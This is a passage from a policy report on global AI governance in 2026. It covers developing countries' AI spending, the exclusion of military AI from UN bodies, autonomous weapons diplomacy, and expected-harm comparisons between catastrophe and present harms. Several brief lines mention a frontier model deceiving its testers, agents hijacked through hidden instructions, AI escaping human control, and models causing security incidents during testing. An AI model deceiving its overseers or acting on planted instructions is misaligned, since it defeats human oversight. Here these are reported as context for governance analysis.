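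### What poor governments can afford

Fear of being left behind can also lead a government to spend money badly. In the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank describes incentives for AI investors, including a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data centre companies. It warns that excessive incentives may leave the public with much of the financial risk while companies take much of the return. Countries could also undercut one another until none gains much from the investment.

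In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the American think tank Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that many governments have too much debt for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. Grigorian thinks they still have a cheaper option, which is to adopt AI by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively.

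This advice fits the evidence from the Kenyan clinics, where the benefit came from using a foreign model well. It may disappoint the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Adoption leaves a country dependent, but a government that pays for local-language testing and trains its own engineers is more than a mere user, and it can do both for much less than it costs to compete for data centres.

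### Whether the argument serves those who oppose regulation

The fear of being left behind is convenient for people who would oppose regulation anyway. President Trump called concerns about AI's risks a "hoax". The United States rejected international AI controls at the September Security Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China has called for shared global governance but has also dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). AI companies lobbying against a testing law in California can cite African clinics that the law would hardly affect.

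An argument can be right even if powerful people find it useful, but their other policies show how much they care about poor countries' access. The US government rejected international controls three months after using national controls to cut off every foreign user of two models. Together, these decisions leave Nigeria without shared safety rules or secure access. The South Centre's position is much harder to dismiss as a cover for industry, because companies would probably resist mandatory technology transfer and national control over training data.

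The argument is also a weaker objection to rules on use than its supporters tend to suggest, because people also miss out on AI's benefits when it is deployed carelessly. A requirement to test the cattle tool on Kenyan breeds would have delayed it, but the herders in Kiambu County might still be using it.

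## The case for bringing military AI onto the agenda

The remit of the main international AI bodies covers a chatbot that gives a tuberculosis patient bad advice in Hausa and a frontier model that deceives its testers, but not a drone that picks its own human targets. People who want military AI included argue that governments have left out the one use of AI that is often meant to kill. They add that military competition could bring about the catastrophes that civilian forums aim to prevent. Experts in one survey ranked military use as the most severe AI risk.

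### How the exclusion works

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, confines both to the non-military domain. UN officials repeated this limit while preparing the Geneva meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The Panel reads the limit as also excluding military misuse of chemistry and biology. It could therefore warn in the United Nations report that "novice private actors" might misuse AI in biotechnology, but it could not examine what a state's weapons laboratory might do with the same AI.

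The non-military wording is older than the Panel. In 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and China sponsored another on capacity-building. Both governments restricted their texts to non-military systems. In November 2026 a UN committee approved another draft on non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

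The AI summits also set military AI apart, though less explicitly. The governments at Bletchley wrote nothing about armies. In Seoul, ministers worried about models that could help "non-state actors" make chemical or biological weapons, wording that excludes help to governments. In Paris in 2025, France handled weapons separately, through a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons that a smaller group of countries signed.

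Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The Act does apply if somebody later uses a military system for civilian purposes. It could therefore cover image-recognition software that a company sells to a farmer, but not much the same software sold to an army.

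The usual reason for keeping military AI off the agenda at the UN is a division of labour. The General Assembly sends disarmament to its First Committee, and specialised talks on weapons take place in Geneva. Officials describe the Global Dialogue as a complement to existing forums, so on this view it can leave military AI to them.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target based on what its sensors detect, without a person choosing that target. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that some such weapons have existed for years, with narrow limits on what they attack, where and for how long. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Its crew decides when to switch it on, and it is unlikely to target civilians by mistake. Treaty supporters worry more about a weapon that could spend hours searching a town for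 people to attack.

Most armed drones do not count as autonomous weapons if a pilot chooses the target, however many people they kill. Public debate often blurs this distinction. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes drone strikes in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over one weekend, but does not indicate that the drones chose their own targets. The strikes are good evidence of how drones harm civilians in a poor country at war, but they support a treaty on autonomous weapons only if autonomy would make such attacks worse.

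Autonomy would plausibly make drones more dangerous in the hands of militias. Jamming the radio link can stop a piloted drone, and a militia needs an operator for each one it flies. A drone that finds its own targets has neither limitation. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible.

Armies also use AI to suggest targets. Software may sort through phone records and video and recommend a person or building. An officer then approves the strike, which may use an ordinary bomb. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. It also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems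 as tools for analysts.

An invented example shows why an officer's approval may offer little protection. Suppose software monitors 100,000 men, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and flags 95 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians. Its list contains 950 fighters and 1,980 civilians, so about two thirds of the names are mistakes even though the software is right about most people. An officer could approve the whole list in about 16 hours at 20 seconds a name. Spending half an hour checking each name would take 1,465 hours.

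A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this system, because a person makes the final decision. Anyone who wants military AI on the agenda because of what happened in Gaza therefore needs more than the treaty most campaigners have asked for.

### Who wants a treaty

According to Human Rights Watch, most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. They would allow other autonomous weapons, such as missile defences, under rules that keep a person in control.

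"Meaningful human control" could require someone to approve each strike, which would rule out most autonomy. It could also mean that a commander understands the weapon, sets the area and time in which it operates, and can call it off. Governments that agree on the phrase may still disagree about which weapons it permits.

Developing countries have done much of the diplomatic work. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué and called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding agreement. Fifteen Caribbean states followed in September with a declaration on the human impacts of autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records. West African states made a similar demand in the Freetown Communiqué of April 2024, after a regional conference in Sierra Leone.

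The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also back their demand. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations, campaigns for one too.

Countries that cannot afford advanced weapons have an obvious interest in limiting those of other countries, but developing countries' votes show that they are not united on military AI either.

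### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly first passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and passed others in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it also voted on military AI more broadly and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch lists the opponents for 2023 and 2024, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists them for 2025.

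| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
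| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Each year, about nine in ten of the states that voted on the autonomous weapons resolution supported it, but the opposition changed more. India first opposed the resolution, then abstained, and by 2025 neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. China abstained in all three votes.

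The Assembly's First Committee votes on these texts before the full Assembly does. Support there fell from 164 states in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). It recovered to 163 in autumn 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support is broad but has not grown since 2023.

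There was also less agreement than these majorities suggest, because none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations. In 2023 the Assembly asked Guterres for a report, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch says the 2024 text did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The sponsors won more votes by leaving out negotiations, which many of them wanted most.

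The nuclear vote divided governments far more, and it concerned the military use of AI where a mistake could kill the most people. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no. Among them were the United States, Britain and France, which had promised in 2022 to keep people involved in all decisions critical to using nuclear weapons. A no vote therefore does not mean that a state wants to automate a launch, but the six were unwilling to accept the Assembly's version of the demand.

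### What the Geneva talks decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014. They decide by consensus, so in practice one government can block a proposal that every other government supports. Human Rights Watch names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly used this power.

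In September 2026 the talks produced a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The members then held a review conference from 16 to 21 November, where treaty supporters hoped to start negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this group. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

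Russia blocked the week's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and delegates never formally adopted an agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the bargaining from a treaty supporter's point of view.

At first, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. The protocol then became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they considered a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was in the text by 3:30 a.m.

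The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. A group of government experts will write the text, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia or the United States could let the experts finish the text and still refuse to make it binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". It is some progress on paper, since in 2023 the members told their experts only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now the experts are to write the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) understandably regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, since the 2026 deadline it had proposed with Guterres will pass without negotiations having begun.

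Among the opponents, Russia also argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Humanitarian law does require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. But those duties fall on people, and treaty supporters doubt that a commander can carry them out when a machine chooses the target after launch. The law also does not settle how much a commander must know about a weapon's likely behaviour before using it, but a new agreement could.

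### REAIM and the Security Council

The second set of talks, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, covers more kinds of military AI, including targeting software, but has even less legal force. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number supported a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not.

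The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. REAIM lost signatories over the same years that the civilian summits gained them. The 35 signatories accepted 20 voluntary principles, such as keeping people responsible for AI-enabled weapons, setting clear chains of command and testing systems thoroughly.

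The Assembly's work on military AI is also at an early stage. In 2025 it decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. Three days of talks were proposed, with no "fixed endpoint", according to a UN transcript.

At the UN Security Council's briefing on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, Pakistan set out its condition for slowing AI and the United States rejected international controls. Speakers did not keep civilian and military AI separate. Pakistan's foreign minister, for example, raised poorer countries' access to the technology.

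The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly usually cannot. But the United States and Russia, which resisted a treaty mandate in Geneva, could each veto one in the Council. The Council discussed technology and conflict again on 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended. Spoljaric told it that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

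### Why governments keep the subjects apart

The best argument for keeping military AI out of civilian talks is that the talks might collapse if it were included. Governments created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, but they have never passed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons without votes against. A state with a secret weapons programme would have reason to obstruct a body that planned to study it. If the Global Dialogue then failed, developing countries would lose a place to raise jobs, computing power and AI's failures in their languages, and they might gain nothing on weapons in return.

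However, excluding weapons has not guaranteed agreement. The UN committee's draft in November 2026 covered only non-military AI, yet it passed by just 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. That one vote doesn't show that adding weapons would be harmless, because including them might have increased the opposition.

Another good reason to leave military AI to arms-control bodies is that they employ people who understand military law and know how armies choose targets. The CCW's members also showed in 1995 that they can act early, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. But they last added a protocol in 2003. After more than 12 years of discussing autonomous weapons, they have guiding principles and a definition, and they have two more years to write a text.

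Civilian researchers have some of the relevant expertise. An army that uses AI agents to plan operations needs to know what these researchers have learned about hijacking such agents with hidden instructions, since an enemy could try this. Civilian and military organizations can also use the same models. Anthropic, for example, planned to offer Mythos to NATO as well as to banks.

The General Assembly could use this overlap by letting the UN Panel assess what AI systems can do in military use, while treaty talks on the rules stay with the CCW in Geneva. The Panel published its first report only about five months after its appointment, and no UN scientific panel currently assesses military AI. Much of the evidence is secret, so a report on military AI would have large gaps. A government in West Africa, for example, could still learn from it how reliably commercially available software distinguishes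 fighters from civilians.

### A treaty without the military powers

Governments that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to do so if the talks remain blocked. Two earlier groups did this after talks within the CCW disappointed them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated their own treaty in 1997, and the Norwegian-led Oslo Process resulted in a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

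The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. The bans still led many other countries to destroy their stocks and made the weapons harder to defend in public. But members can leave when they feel threatened. In December 2025 the General Assembly urged support for the landmine treaty amid reports that several countries intended to withdraw, according to the UN.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A treaty without Russia, the United States, China and Israel would also leave out some of the states investing most in these weapons, and would bind mainly countries less likely to build them. Its members could also agree not to buy the weapons, host them or supply their parts. Such a promise from neighbouring states may be worth having for Sierra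 Leone or Costa Rica even if Russia and the United States never sign.

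## How a possible catastrophe can be weighed against a present harm

An international body with a limited budget has to compare risks as different as an autonomous weapon, a mistranslated prescription and an AI system that nobody can stop. The standard way is to estimate the expected harm of each, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected harm as 100 certain deaths.

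Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that the international risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks this way. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

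The experts gave five risks a chance above 10 percent even if governments and companies took only pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These were dangerous AI capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and the concentration of power. The last three are closer to developing countries' complaints, so ranking risks by expected harm does not automatically favour people who put frontier models first.

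### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers often break risk down further:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance of a dangerous event, exposure is the number of people it would reach, and vulnerability is the share of those people it would harm.

Suppose two countries each face a 2 percent chance per year of a cyberattack on hospital software. In the richer one, 10 million patients depend on the software, and an attack would kill 1 in 100,000 of them because the hospitals keep paper records and have spare staff. In the poorer one, 4 million patients depend on it, but an attack would kill 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is two deaths a year in the richer country and eight in the poorer one, although the poorer country uses less AI.

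Saeri and colleagues used "vulnerability" more broadly, to cover exposure and sensitivity to harm. Their experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups, and suppliers of computing power and data as the least vulnerable. But the study compared roles rather than countries, so it cannot show whether a patient in Kenya is more vulnerable than one in Canada. The experts also gave fairly low ratings to agriculture and other sectors that use little AI.

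"Existential risk" usually means a threat to the survival of humanity or to its whole future. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* (*A New AI Lexicon*, AI Now Institute, October 2021), Singh and Vale object that this definition is based only on the hazard. They argue that exposure and vulnerability also determine what counts as existential, because a shock that a rich country would survive might destroy a poorer population with weak institutions and no safety net.

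They give three examples: autonomous weapons that rich countries develop and use in poorer ones, the loss of offshored work, and the mining and electronic waste associated with AI hardware. They conclude that these present dangers are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those usually discussed in the literature on existential risk.

The essay makes a good case that vulnerability matters but does not establish the equivalence. Singh and Vale do not estimate how many people any of the three dangers would kill. Their figures for the Philippines show how often call centres used chatbots but not what happened to the workers.

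The UN Panel judged poorer countries more vulnerable to misuse of AI as well, so the formula gives them a reason to worry about both present harms and catastrophes, though someone still has to quantify each.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would kill 80 million people, about 1 percent of humanity, and that faulty AI systems already kill 40,000 people a year in poor countries. The two expected harms are equal if the catastrophe has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, because 80 million ÷ 2,000 = 40,000. If the chance is higher, the catastrophe is the larger expected harm.

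Many people believe that a harm matters more when its victim is already badly off. A priority weight reflects this belief by counting such a person's loss more heavily when harms are added up. It differs from the equal weight LaForge asked for on risks that matter to developing countries, because it applies to people rather than risks and gives those who are badly off more than equal weight.

If each death in a poor country counts three times, the present harm rises from 40,000 to 120,000. But if four-fifths of the catastrophe's victims also live in poor countries, those 64 million deaths count as 192 million, and adding the other 16 million gives 208 million. The break-even probability is then 120,000 ÷ 208,000,000, or about 0.058 percent, only slightly higher than the 0.05 percent without weighting.

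Four-fifths is a reasonable share to assume, since high-income countries have only about 17 percent of the world's people. For a priority weight *w* and a share *s* of the catastrophe's victims in poor countries, the break-even probability is:

0.05% × *w* ÷ (1 + (*w* − 1) × *s*)

| Share of the catastrophe's victims in poor countries | Deaths there count once | Count 3 times | Count 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
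| None | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| One-fifth | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| Four-fifths | 0.05% | 0.058% | 0.061% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.05% | 0.054% | 0.055% |

If four-fifths of the victims were in poor countries, even an enormous weight could not raise the threshold above 0.0625 percent. The weight matters much more if the catastrophe would largely spare poor countries, as an attack on rich countries' power grids might. But if poor countries are especially vulnerable, their share of the victims should be above four-fifths, and the weight matters even less.

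The share of each harm that a policy could prevent has a much larger effect. Suppose a government can fund either international tests of frontier models or better checks on AI in clinics, at the same cost. If the tests would reduce *p* by a twentieth and the checks would prevent half of the 40,000 deaths, the tests save more lives only when *p* is above 0.5 percent. If instead the tests would halve *p* and the checks would prevent a twentieth of the deaths, the threshold falls a hundredfold, to 0.005 percent.

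Ranking risks by expected harm is only part of deciding where to spend money. Saeri and colleagues report that ISO 31000 advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm, but following that advice would move money from small risks that are easy to fix to a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

Evidence on how much of each risk could be prevented is poor. Experts in the Delphi study, a survey in which participants see each other's reasons and can revise their answers, put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent. They thought pragmatic precautions would cut it by more than two-fifths, to about 12 percent. However, Saeri and colleagues described the precautions so briefly that each expert may have imagined different ones, and did not ask which measures would work or how much those measures would cost.

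### How much the estimates of *p* differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, a larger event than the one in the example. Experts gave separate forecasts for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

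The table shows the median expert's forecasts, with rough yearly rates calculated by spreading each risk evenly over the period.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Per year | Rapid progress | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.04% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2100 | 2% | 0.03% | 10% | 0.14% |

The forecast for 2030 is more than 12 times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so a minister's view of how fast AI will improve affects the ranking far more than a priority weight of three.

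This catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so a yearly probability of about 0.005 percent is enough for its expected deaths to equal 40,000 present deaths a year. Every yearly rate in the table is higher. AI failures would have to kill about 140,000 people a year to match the expected deaths at the lowest rate, and nearly 1.8 million to match those at the highest. Nobody has counted how many people AI failures kill in poor countries, so we cannot tell from this comparison which harm is larger.

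Medians also hide disagreement between individuals. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. An official who used the mean would therefore work with a probability more than three times as high as one who used the median, based on the same answers.

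AI experts also tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments in which estimates of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

The Delphi results are higher still and hard to reconcile with the 2026 forecasts. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The 2026 forecasters gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to any AI-driven event that killed as few as 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Delphi definition of catastrophe also covered harm to democracy, rights and privacy, which may explain part of the gap. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists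 may be unusually worried about their own subject.

### Harms without a number

Critics of comparing risks by expected harm object that it leaves out risks nobody can quantify. Researchers can estimate deaths from a faulty diagnostic tool, but it is much harder to quantify the harm when a government changes its vote because a foreign power might cut off its access to AI. If an official enters no figure for that harm, it counts as zero in the total.

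A single severity scale only partly solves the problem. The scale MIT FutureTech published for the Delphi study puts more than a million deaths, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state in the same top level. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across different kinds of harm, and that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change.

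One reply is that an official who cannot estimate a harm can still ask how large it would have to be to change the decision, as with the 140,000 deaths above. If the answer is implausibly high, the official can decide without an estimate. If it is plausible, there is good reason to fund research before ranking the harm last. This works well for medical errors and lost jobs, which somebody could count. For political coercion or the loss of a language, it is probably better to list the harm beside the total and let governments argue about it than to invent a value for it.

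The risk of catastrophe also can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe how often advanced AI escapes human control. A body that accepted only measured risks would leave out the danger that worries many frontier researchers most.

### People who would be outvoted by a sum

People who bear a risk may also object to being denied help because the total harm elsewhere is larger. Suppose the 40,000 deaths in the example fall among 4 million patients who depend on the same bad system. Each patient's yearly chance of dying from it is 1 in 100. If *p* is 0.05 percent, the average person's yearly chance of dying in the catastrophe is about 1 in 200,000. The expected deaths are equal, but each patient faces a risk 2,000 times greater. A patient could reasonably say that she has a stronger claim to protection than someone facing the smaller risk.

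The usual reply is that the catastrophe's victims would have claims too, and that most of them would also be poor. If *p* were 0.5 percent, the catastrophe's expected toll would be 400,000 deaths a year, and refusing to add up claims would mean protecting 40,000 people instead of ten times as many. But this reply does not answer the patient's complaint about how unevenly the risk is shared.

A better reply is to combine the sum of expected harms with a limit on the risk anyone has to bear. Governments could agree, for example, that no public health system may expose its patients to more than a certain chance of death from AI errors, and then spend the remaining money according to expected harm. Limits could also protect people from catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A strict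 limit costs money that might save more lives elsewhere, so both patients and the people who would pay for it have reason to want a say in setting it.

### Who supplies the estimates

When estimates are this far apart, the ranking of risks can depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question about extinction similar to one researchers were asked in 2023. Their mean estimate was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to who chose to attend.

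The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 and asked instead what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 9 percent named misinformation and 7 percent named jobs.

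Both results can be true, because a researcher may think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of *p*, and a government can't work out how much to spend from either survey.

Whoever advises the government influences its decision whether or not they use numbers. A minister who pays for clinic checks instead of frontier tests has already judged the two risks, and others can challenge that judgement more easily if the minister writes down the assumptions. An international body could put the same question to several groups, including people in the countries most affected, and publish the full range of answers with the break-even probability. A government that distrusted the experts could then use its own *p*.

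Asking AI models instead of the experts would produce more agreement, but not necessarily better estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 extinction question. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models may agree simply because their developers trained them on much the same text.

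## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from other harms

Ranking AI risks matters most if the risks compete for attention, and many critics of the catastrophe-first agenda believe they do. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar charge on behalf of the Global South, accusing wealthy people who worry about existential risk of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

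The charge could mean that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, that it uses up diplomats' time, or that it takes money from developing countries. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true while the others are false.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in how they were written.

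Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences in ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5 scale) | Likelihood (1–10 scale) | Impact (1–10 scale) |
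|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

Only the drop of 0.42 in May suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed significance (*p* = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The June experiment left out Britain, though, so British readers may react differently.

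This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans care less about present harms, but weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

No other team appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a related test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, but the test did not measure whether attention to catastrophe distracts people from other harms.

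The result may not carry over to developing countries. A reader in Lusaka may have seen little reporting on how AI fails locally, so foreign headlines about extinction could make up more of what she knows about AI. But if her cousin has just lost a call-centre job, the headlines may not distract her at all.

The survey result applies even less well to diplomats, because a survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while the chair of a meeting has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

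### Diplomatic time

Development received more attention at the AI summits between Bletchley and New Delhi, while safety went from being the subject of the meeting to one theme among several. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attention to catastrophe had crowded out development. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), which covers 103 documents on AI governance from 2020 to 2026, describes the same shift from catastrophic risk to access, capacity and impact. Only five of the documents are legally binding, so the change was mostly in what governments talked about.

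Development may therefore have displaced safety, at least in the declarations. But the safety institutes kept testing models, and diplomats have since returned some attention to safety. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, and the agenda covered AI divides and human oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

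In November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres used it to call for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. He also warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", a concern he shares with people who worry most about dependency. So a small island state co-hosted the summit when AI safety returned to the diplomatic calendar, and the case made there for safety was partly about power.

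New meetings let governments discuss more subjects without giving them more diplomats. In 2027 a foreign ministry with two officials who work on AI would have to prepare for the Swiss summit, the Global Dialogue in New York and the talks on autonomous weapons. Any week they spent on thresholds for frontier models would leave them less time for funding for skills or computing power. The poorest countries have the fewest officials to spare, so the claim about diplomatic time is more plausible for them than for the summits as a whole.

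### Money for safety and money for capacity

Britain has the clearest budget for AI safety. Its science and technology ministry (DSIT 2025) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four years, a 9 percent cut before inflation. In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

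The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it.

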